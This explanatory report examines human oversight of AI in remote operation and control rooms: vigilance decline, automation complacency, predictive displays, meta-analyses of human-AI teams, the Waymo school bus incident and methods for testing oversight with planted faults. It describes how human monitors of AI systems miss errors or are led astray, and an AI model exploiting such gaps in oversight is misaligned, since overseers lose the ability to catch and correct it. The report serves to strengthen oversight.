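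Vehicles can enter a safe state when they lose the connection. Motional's cars stop or stay in a safe position if this happens while a helper is assisting them. Waymo's cars can continue driving until they find somewhere to pull over, and if one of the company's centres fails, another takes over its requests. Markey's office objects that this approach assumes a car can reach a safe place without help, when it may have requested help because it was stuck.

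The problem is worse for a car under remote driving. Its software may have handed over control because it couldn't handle the situation, and if the connection drops, the software has to stop the car alone. Low speed also helps here, since a car at 10 mph can stop in about a metre and a half once it brakes. But if a mobile network fails across a district, many stopped cars could block streets, as in the San Francisco blackout.

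Surgery and power grids have no such safe state, so local people or equipment must be able to continue the work without instructions. In trading, an exchange can cancel a firm's open orders when the firm's connection drops, but the firm may then be unable to sell the shares it already holds.

Reconnecting is also risky. Queued commands may no longer be appropriate, and the operator's last view of the system may be minutes old. The system should discard old commands and show its current state before accepting new commands. If a connection keeps dropping and returning, it is safer to leave control with the local person or machine until the link has been stable for a while.

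### Predicting the present

Engineers can hide part of the delay with a predictive display, which combines the last picture received with the commands sent since then and a model of how the vehicle moves. The display draws the vehicle where it should be now, so the driver sees the effect of a steering movement immediately.

A related method, the Smith predictor, uses a model of the vehicle to calculate how it would respond without the delay, so that the driver or controller doesn't keep correcting an error that earlier commands have already fixed. *Vehicle Teleoperation* compares it with a method in which the remote station sends a series of target positions and the car steers itself from one to the next. The car then makes the fastest corrections itself, as in supervisory control.

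Trained models can also adjust the driver's commands. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) tested neural-network assistance on a small vehicle. Without assistance, a wheel ended up 15 cm over the edge of the lane on a banked road, at a latency of 500 ms and a speed of 1.2 metres a second. The deviations were much smaller with it. Each result is an average of only three trials, and the vehicle moved at walking pace, so this is weak evidence for cars in traffic.

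*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) tested predicted-path guidance with nine drivers. A run counted as valid only if the vehicle didn't roll over, stay off the road for five seconds or average less than 18 km/h. Averages from valid runs can show whether the guidance makes driving smoother, but they leave out the accidents that are most important to prevent.

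Kamtam and colleagues report that predictive methods perform worse as delay grows or fluctuates, which is when operators need them most. Asif and colleagues note that predictive methods in surgical robots have had little validation.

Prediction also works better for the operator's own machine than for its surroundings. At 30 mph, a car moves 6.7 metres in half a second, and the computer can estimate most of that movement because it knows the commands. A pedestrian walks only about 70 cm in that time, but that may take them from the pavement into the road. The prediction also can't include a child who ran out from behind a parked van after the car sent its last picture.

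The operator may then mistake the predicted picture for a live one. When a delayed picture stutters or freezes, the operator can see that something is wrong. A smooth, AI-generated picture could keep showing an empty road after the connection has failed, much as FirstEnergy's screens seemed normal after its alarms had stopped working. In surgery, a predicted image might show an instrument in the right place but miss bleeding that has just begun.

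Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the last real picture visible and drawing the predicted position over it as an outline. The screen should also show how old the picture is, and the prediction should disappear after a short time without new data. To test such a display, researchers could make an unpredicted obstacle appear during the delay and measure how soon drivers brake with and without the prediction. If the prediction makes drivers brake later, that would outweigh the benefit of smoother steering.

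## Do people at the screen notice when the AI is wrong?

People catch some of an AI's errors, but they catch fewer when it has performed steadily for a while and they have other work to do. They also sometimes overrule it when it is right. If the AI is rarely wrong, these mistaken interventions can easily outnumber the useful ones. Much of the evidence comes from volunteers in laboratories, so it may not fully apply to trained operators.

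### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, which covers process plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Automation also erodes the skills operators need to take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades without practice, so someone who has watched an automated process for years may now control it like a beginner. They have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.

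Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn this. An operator who has to react quickly to a failure in an automated plant does so without that knowledge. Waymo's remote helpers are in a similar position with every new request.

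Bainbridge also thought that nobody could effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, which FirstEnergy's operators didn't do in 2003. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's last objection is about logic rather than psychology. A company installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". The operators at Yokkaichi faced the same problem when the AI began moving valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

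### How attention declines

Research on long watches began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their patrols went on, even though they were well trained and highly motivated. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a pointer that moved around a plain dial in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that some participants watched for two hours, while others had a 30-minute break after the first half hour.

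*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research for a book on tank crews, reports that participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. A break restored performance completely, and a telephone message urging participants to try harder also sharply improved it. Warning them to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone made no difference.

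A fall in detections can mean that people can no longer tell a signal from normal movement as well as before, or that they have become more reluctant to report one. Researchers separate these explanations by also counting false reports:

sensitivity = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Suppose a watcher at first reports 90% of the signals and 5% of the non-signals, which gives a sensitivity of 2.9. An hour later the figures are 80% and 1.9%. Sensitivity is still 2.9, so the watcher can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but needs stronger evidence to report one. If the watcher had still reported 5% of the non-signals, sensitivity would have fallen to 2.5.

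*Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline often reflects this kind of reluctance, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those where signals are hard to distinguish or events follow one another quickly. An operator who misses an AI's error may therefore have seen something odd and decided it was probably nothing.

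Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not hold for every task. In experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, people watched for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another, people watching three displays got worse from the first signal. The review doesn't resolve this contradiction, so the clock test alone can't be used to predict how well an operator will watch a wall of varied displays.

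The limit probably matters most when people have almost nothing to do. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) describes this problem in partly automated cars, where a driver on a monotonous motorway must stay ready for a failure that rarely comes. Staff who answer a steady stream of requests, such as robotaxi helpers, have less of this problem.

### Steady automation and divided attention

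*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. The software corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others.

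For half of one group, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the other half it always caught 9. For a second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

People in the group with changing reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed. Those in the group with constant reliability caught far fewer, although both groups had been about equally good at watching the gauges without help. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults per block or seven. They seem to have formed an early opinion of the software and stopped checking it, even when it missed almost half the faults.

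The researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes to imitate a complete failure. The constant group, which had come to rely on steady automation, got better at detection but still did not reach the other group's level.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. Participants' detection of failures began to differ between constant and changing software reliability after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the software's reliability. The design closely matches that of the earlier report, so the 40 people may include that report's 24 participants, and the two publications should not count as independent confirmation.

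This last result matters for control rooms, where operators often also answer telephones, plan maintenance and deal with alarms. An organisation can't assume that a person who could check the AI well as their only task will also do so alongside other work. The software in these experiments was much less reliable than a plant would accept. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance with software that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they didn't test this.

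### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The 1992 report also describes a test of what happens when people return to manual control. Another 24 young adults worked in ten-minute blocks. Most did all three tasks by hand, then let software do one, then took it back, and repeated this four times. A control group never used the automation. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance after the return to manual control, and automating one task often helped people do the others.

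This is reassuring for brief handovers, but ten minutes is too short for people to forget a skill. Bainbridge was concerned about months or years without practice, and the researchers left open what longer periods of automation would do. A better test would give the same simulated failure to operators who still run a process by hand and to colleagues who have spent a year only watching it. Until someone runs that test, her claim about lost skill is plausible but less well supported than the finding that people check steady automation poorly.

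The researchers had also built small irregularities into the automated tasks, such as a target that slowly drifted. Participants reported noticing half of them in the joystick task, 40% in gauge monitoring and a quarter in fuel management. These figures may be too low, because participants reported only after each block ended and could have forgotten some of what they saw.

### Following bad advice

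AI advice can lead people away from a correct answer they would have reached without it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for software defects, some with the help of an AI that described images and judged whether they contained a defect. The AI improved accuracy overall, but when it misjudged a defect, people who had its help were right in only 20.3% of cases, compared with 32.2% for people working without it, a drop of more than a third. These cases were difficult even for people working alone.

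Checking advice also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, to find out whether people and AI generally do better together. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

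Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0 means no difference, and about 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium effect.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
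| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is more relevant to an organisation that already has a good AI and wants a person to make it safer.

The result depends heavily on who is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both the person and the AI when people were better alone (+0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made its results worse (−0.54). One research team used the same experimental set-up for different tasks:

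| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes, and a person working with the AI would make 310. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI can't tell which of its answers to reject. This explanation fits Bainbridge's "impossible task", but the experiments didn't test it directly.

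These averages don't show whether a critical system needs a human overseer. In more than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is different from overseeing a process that is already running. The results also varied widely between experiments. Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored better alone slightly favours the single performer, because luck can raise either score. An average also counts all mistakes equally, but an overseer who prevents an explosion is clearly worth having even if they make ten harmless mistakes.

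The 2026 analysis warrants some extra caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. The comparison with the better single performer uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. Still, the analysis reached a similar conclusion to the earlier one, even though the two used almost entirely different studies.

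### The school bus in Austin

The person can also be the one who introduces the error. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. The preliminary account by US accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the following sequence:

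1. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles overtook the bus.
3. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus from the Waymo car's side of the road.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed.

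Nobody crashed. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

The car's software had correctly stopped, but the agent's answer led the car to drive on, so this wasn't automation bias. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce errors as well as miss them. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, so it's unclear whether the agent misread the picture, misunderstood the question or clicked the wrong button. The agent may also have seen other vehicles driving past and concluded that the signals were off.

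The case doesn't prove that the car would have been safer without a helper. Texas officials had counted at least 19 earlier illegal passes since the start of the school year (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Reuters). Waymo said a software problem had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. It recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December, about a month before the January incident.

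A human check reduces errors only if the helpers are wrong less often than the software would be in the same cases. Waymo could test this by checking the helpers' answers and the software's best guesses against the recordings for a sample of requests, and counting the mistakes of each. The seriousness of the mistakes also matters, because a wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was picking up children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting unnecessarily.

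### When errors are rare

The better an AI becomes, the harder it is for an overseer to improve on it. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An operator catches 90 of the 100 wrong ones, which is very good by the standards of the experiments above, but also overrides 999 of the 99,900 correct ones, or only 1%.

The operator overrides the AI 1,089 times, and 90 of those overrides are correct, about 1 in 12. If colleagues review these decisions, the operator will look unreliable and will probably start to override less often. The table compares this operator with one who is equally good at telling when the AI is wrong, as measured by the sensitivity formula, but who wants stronger evidence before overriding it.

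| | Steps in readily | Steps in reluctantly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 90 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 10 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 999 | 100 |
| All overrides | 1,089 | 170 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 8% | 41% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 1,009 | 130 |

The reluctant operator makes far fewer wrong decisions but lets three times as many of the AI's errors through. Without any overseer, there would be 100 wrong decisions, fewer than with either operator.

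Whether oversight is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The operator who steps in readily prevents 90 AI errors but makes 999 unnecessary overrides, which does more good than harm if an AI error is more than about 11 times as harmful as an unnecessary override. For the operator who steps in reluctantly, the ratio only has to be above about 1.4. The readier operator is the better choice only if the ratio is above 45, as it might be when an unnecessary override means a short delay and an AI error could kill someone. The ratio may be much lower on a power grid, because disconnecting a healthy line on a false suspicion can itself be dangerous.

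Rare errors also make it hard for operators to learn how far to trust the AI. At this error rate, an operator who gets 500 recommendations per shift would see a wrong one every two shifts on average. If the AI made 100 times fewer errors, that would become one every 200 shifts, and a new operator might work for most of a year without seeing the AI fail. Operators also often don't find out whether an override was right. If a grid operator rejects advice to switch off a line and nothing goes wrong, the advice may have been wrong, or the operator may have been lucky.

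Operators who lose confidence in their own overrides may start approving everything. Others may see each override as proof that the AI was wrong and lose confidence in it. Either way, they stop judging each recommendation on its merits, much as plant operators silence unimportant alarms and Citigroup's trader dismissed the warnings.

### Students and trained operators

People in experiments often differ from those who run critical systems. One experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) used 33 people from a German university's participant pool, who were 29 years old on average and received course credit or €10 an hour. They had to have normal or corrected vision and speak fluent German, and the study does not mention any railway experience.

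Such a study can show how people in general react to an AI's misses and false alarms, but not how a train controller with ten years' experience would react, because the controller knows what usually appears on the track and could be blamed for an accident. Expertise should help people recognise wrong advice, as the results for bird pictures suggest. The 2026 meta-analysis also found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

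Training does not prevent lapses of attention, however. The wartime radar observers were trained and knew what a missed submarine could mean, but their attention still lapsed. Laboratory conditions may even make people look more attentive than they would be at work, because participants know someone is watching them and the AI usually fails several times within an hour, while an operator at a well-run plant might wait months for a failure.

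TenneT's trial of GridOptions had the right participants, senior grid operators, but included no bad suggestions. The game-testing experiment included bad advice but did not take place in a control room. A study that combined the strengths of both would put experienced operators through normal shifts on a simulator, with their attention divided among other duties, and give them a few wrong recommendations that they had no reason to expect.

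### When people do catch errors

People are most likely to catch an AI's errors when they know something it doesn't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which one person worked with a team of AI agents that ran X-ray measurements and analysed the data. The person often spotted problems that took scientific judgement or a look at the results to notice, especially when one of the agents had charted the results.

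Excluding self-corrections, that person made 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, and the AI agent that led the team made 18%, 25% and 22%. The person also made some mistakes, mostly slips, misread statuses and poor estimates. In the third experiment they said that no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent corrected them by pointing to files on the disk. These percentages cover only errors that somebody found, so they don't measure how many the whole team missed.

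An independent source of information also helps people notice errors. Citigroup's trader missed the error on the order screen but noticed it on a separate risk screen.

Practice can also make people better at detecting signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment in which people's performance stayed stable throughout the watch after they had practised a detection task several hundred times and it had become automatic. In other studies, people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, even when signals had become rare for both groups. An operator who has seen many AI failures in training may therefore recognise a real one more easily.

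The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence did not significantly change the results. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is an association and other features of those experiments could be responsible. An explanation might also raise average results by persuading people to accept good advice, without helping them reject bad advice.

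In the game-testing experiment, people who saw only the AI's judgement were right in 20.3% of the cases it had misjudged. Giving people background knowledge about the task as well raised this to 27.4%. That recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy lost by using the AI, but they still did worse than people who had never seen its answer.

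## What makes oversight work, and how can it be tested?

Oversight works when the operator has the information, time and controls to correct the AI, and is alert and willing enough to use them. Most of this depends on the people who design the screen, the job and the organisation. Planting known faults and counting how many the operators correct in time is a better test of oversight than asking operators whether they feel in control.

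### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers can reliably reduce risk only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, meaning that some action open to them would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to recognise the danger and choose that action. They also need the self-control to decide to act and follow through, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

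A person lacks causal power if their stop button is broken or if colleagues ignore their input by default. In remote control rooms, controls more often fail because they work too slowly or affect too little. Citigroup's trader needed three and a half minutes to cancel the basket of orders, and FirstEnergy's operators could disconnect only a few customers remotely.

Epistemic access usually fails because the screen shows the equipment's state incorrectly. At Milford Haven, the control system displayed a shut valve as open. More data would not necessarily have helped, because overseers need only enough information to choose the right action, and extra data can hide that information.

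Self-control fails when the job is too dull or too tiring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Night shifts make this worse. Johnsen and Park note that the accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal all happened between midnight and 5 am. Three accidents are too few to establish a rate, but they also cite research that found a higher accident risk in night work.

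Overseers rarely want an accident, so when they put safety second, it is usually because their employer rewards something else. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that encourage staff to accept AI outputs quickly. For example, if a company judged its robotaxi helpers by answers per hour, a helper who took a second look at a school bus would score worse.

The first two conditions can also affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These perceptions don't show who would have prevented more crashes, but they suggest that people with no real options may stop trying to understand the situation.

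Sterz and colleagues claim that the four conditions are both necessary and sufficient. This claim is hard to apply in practice because power and knowledge come in degrees, and the definitions require only "sufficient" amounts of them. The conditions help diagnose why oversight failed, but only measurement can establish how much knowledge or power is enough for a particular task.

### Three layers of oversight

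Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers monitor individual outputs and can correct or stop them before they cause harm. Systemic overseers, such as developers and safety engineers, study the AI's behaviour over days or weeks and can retrain it or redesign the task. Compliance staff check that the organisation follows regulations and contracts and can order changes.

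Their most detailed example relevant to remote operation is air traffic control. AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts the paths of individual aircraft, warns of collisions and recommends new routes. A recommendation may be wrong because the AI lacks information that the controller has, or because it solves one conflict and creates another. The controller has to work this out while the aircraft keep flying.

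In the real-time layer, controllers compare the AI's output with radar, pilot messages and flight strips (slips used to track each flight). They can accept a recommendation, change it, reject it or check it with someone else. If the risk is high, they can switch off the function and work manually. Their supervisors monitor several sectors of airspace, splitting busy ones and merging quiet ones to keep the workload even.

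In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, engineers and developers review trends every week or month, using logs of accepted and rejected recommendations and of the calculations behind them, such as wind estimates. If controllers in five sectors each reject a few odd turns, each might blame an unusual flight, but the rejections together could show that the AI is using a wrong wind estimate. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

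In air traffic control, compliance staff check logs, incident reports and audits against aviation rules. They work separately from the people who run the traffic, and they can demand evidence or suspend a system. Many air traffic organisations also keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft if the main one becomes unusable.

The example is a worked description rather than a study of a real control centre, so it provides no evidence that three layers reduce accidents. It is useful for finding gaps, and Gaube and colleagues identify unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as one risk. When they applied the same template to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

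The layers also explain why better staff on shift can't fix every problem. Citigroup raised a suspension threshold in March 2020 and left it there for two years. A monthly review of the limits would have revealed this, but a trader could hardly have discovered it during a sale.

### Meaningful human control

Norwegian researchers Johnsen and Park put more of the duty on the organisation. They define "meaningful human control" as the ability of people, technology and organisation together to be under human control to avoid accidents, within the limits of human abilities. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Johnsen and Park prefer it to "human oversight", the term in EU law, because it covers how a company designs, runs and improves the whole system.

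The two approaches overlap, since Sterz and colleagues also discuss technical design and working conditions. The approaches differ most after an accident. If an operator lost track of the situation, Johnsen and Park would first examine whether the screen, training and available time had made it possible to keep track. They argue that companies should not blame operators who had less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation.

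They also rank safety measures by the "hierarchy of controls", an established order of preference. Removing the hazard comes first, then replacing the method with a safer one, then engineering measures such as better alarms, then procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. For a tank that can overflow in ten minutes, a pump too weak to overfill it between inspections would rank above a better alarm, and both would rank above telling operators to be careful.

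The evidence for blaming design is uneven. Johnsen and Park cite studies that attribute 40–50% of accidents to poor design. They reject the popular claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents because, they say, it has no scientific basis. But they then start from the assumption, drawn from a discussion with the design researcher Don Norman, that poor design causes 80% of all accidents. That figure has no better support than the one they reject. Most accidents have several causes, so any such percentage depends heavily on where investigators stop looking for causes.

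Better evidence comes from attempts to change practice. A 2015 report by Britain's HSE found that regulations requiring attention to human factors had a lasting effect on companies' willingness to consider them. Johnsen and colleagues describe a "Captains' Forum" for offshore supply ships, which crews, managers and regulators set up after a rise in collisions and injuries and one death in 2000. Safety then improved significantly. Some of the improvement may have been chance, because better years tend to follow unusually bad ones.

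Johnsen and colleagues have turned the approach into ten activities that companies should complete before a control room opens. Companies have to involve users from the start, analyse the safety-critical tasks, and define everyone's responsibilities, including those of suppliers. Reviewers have also applied CRIOP, the group's method for checking control rooms, to an autonomous ferry in Stockholm.

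### What the screen shows first

Most people work with whatever the screen shows by default, so the screen's designers decide much of what an overseer will notice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that greatly affected the result.

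The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The time saved is valuable when an operator has only minutes to act, but the extra confidence is a concern because people who wrongly feel sure are less likely to ask a colleague or check a second instrument. A company that judged the screen only by speed and user satisfaction would have considered it a success.

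In a control room, the default view should bring together the few measurements that would expose a serious fault, such as the inflow and outflow at Milford Haven. The display should also show the AI's assumptions beside its recommendation, so a controller can see, for example, that a suggested route depends on a wind report from an hour ago.

People also look at the same screen differently. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) used an eye tracker to record where participants looked while watching two robots on six video feeds. The participants then watched replays of some of their shifts of attention and explained them. The patterns varied between participants and between scenarios. The researchers suggest measuring operators' habits before deployment and adjusting the robots' behaviour to suit them, so that a robot doing routine work doesn't distract from one doing something risky.

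This feasibility study did not test whether such adjustments help people catch more errors. The adjustments would also be difficult to make in a control room where several people share a wall of displays. The simpler lesson is that designers should test a screen with several operators, because one person's habits may be unusual.

### Uncertainty and independent judgement

Showing an AI's confidence did not significantly improve results in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Designers can instead use the AI's uncertainty to determine when a person takes part. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers. The designers choose how often the set must contain the correct answer, for example at least 95% of the time. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain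 tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set.

A 95% guarantee still allows up to about 50 sets in 1,000 to leave out the correct answer, and a person who must choose from one of those sets can't be right. Some of those sets may contain only a single wrong answer, which the software will act on without showing anyone. The 95% is also an average over cases like those used to set up the method, so it may not hold in a blackout or a storm. Operators therefore need a "none of these" option, and somebody should regularly check a sample of the cases the software handled alone.

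Designers can also have operators record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from influencing operators in the way it influenced participants in the game-testing experiment, and any disagreement between the two answers can serve as a warning. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, likewise starts by establishing the answer independently.

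The argument for having operators do the whole task before they get any help from the AI is sound, but there is little direct evidence from control rooms. The method also takes time, so it suits decisions made hours ahead, such as the next day's switching on a power grid, much better than responses to an alarm. A less time-consuming version would hide the AI's answer in one case out of 20, chosen at random. That would keep operators in practice and measure how often they disagree with the AI when they haven't seen its answer.

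### Workload and manual skill

An operator's workload can be too low as well as too high. Johnsen and Park recommend listing an operator's tasks, placing them on a timeline, and checking both the busiest and the quietest periods. Air traffic supervisors address both problems by splitting busy sectors and merging quiet ones. A plant could do the same by giving one operator two quiet units at night and only one unit during a start-up.

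A workload limit should come from tests of whether operators still notice errors while handling their normal phone calls and paperwork, because other tasks weakened monitoring in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. A questionnaire in which operators rate their own workload doesn't measure this.

Manual skill needs similar checks. Gaube and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies (Budzyń et al., 2025) as evidence that people can lose skill after working with AI. Such a study can't rule out that other changes over the same period caused the loss, but it covers experienced professionals doing their normal work, which laboratory experiments rarely do.

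Occasional manual shifts and simulator sessions are plausible remedies. To find out if they are enough, a company could switch off the AI in a simulator and time how long operators take to stabilise the process. If that takes 12 minutes and the process becomes dangerous after 8, manual control is not a workable fallback.

### Work that people can do well for a whole shift

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people experience oversight through four workshops, each with three participants from psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

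Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about selective approaches, such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. In later discussions, they said they wanted to understand their role and the AI's decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI. They then built paper models of screens that would help them do this.

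Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, a model of good work from organisational psychology, to produce 12 design considerations. According to SMART, work should be stimulating, let people develop mastery, give them some autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. The workshops can show what people dislike about oversight, but 20 minutes is too short to show how they would feel after months of it.

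A later and much longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and gave feedback on its behaviour. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

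The tutors found the job tolerable and had enough freedom in how to do it. But the work was repetitive, they had little contact with students or one another, and they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers made six changes to the screen for the final weeks. One was a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating. Another let them share conversations with other tutors, which created a sense of community.

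No change to the interface removed the tutors' doubts about whether their work mattered. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect the students' assistant, so the researchers updated the model with it only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that this was a problem with the oversight itself, which a better interface could not solve.

The study had eight participants and no comparison group, and it didn't measure whether happier tutors found more errors. The tutors also reviewed conversations after they had ended, whereas a grid operator may have minutes to act. Still, control rooms can easily have the same problem, because an operator who reports a bad recommendation and never hears back has little reason to report the next one. Engineers could reply to each report with what they found and whether they changed the software, which would also teach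 operators when their doubts are justified.

### How to test oversight with known faults

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check oversight. An auditor can use a checklist that covers, for example, whether staff have had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can run experiments, observing overseers at work to measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Checklists are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight. Experiments provide real evidence of whether oversight works, but they are expensive and their results may not apply to other settings.

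Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. For a critical system this seems too lenient, because Citigroup would have passed an item asking whether traders could cancel their orders. A checklist is better used to decide whether a control room is ready for a test like this one:

1. Fill in the time budget for the task with measured delays. This gives the latest moment at which a command can still prevent harm.
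2. Choose faults with a known correct response, such as a wrong recommendation, a frozen picture or a stuck sensor. Plant only one at a time, so that the reason for a miss is easier to find.
3. Hide the faults among normal cases in a simulator. Operators know that tests take place but not when, and they keep their usual duties.
4. Record whether the operator noticed each fault, when they acted and whether the action was right. Count a correct action after the deadline as a miss.
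5. Count how often operators overrode the AI when it was right.
6. Run similar cases again after telling operators to look for faults.
7. Repeat the test after major changes to the software, staffing or screens.

The sixth step follows *Known Good, Known Bad*, which compares neutral conditions with an explicit request to audit. If operators catch a fault only when they are looking for one, the screen shows the evidence, but their normal work doesn't leave them enough attention to find it. If they miss it even when asked to look, the screen may not show the evidence, or they may not know how to interpret it.

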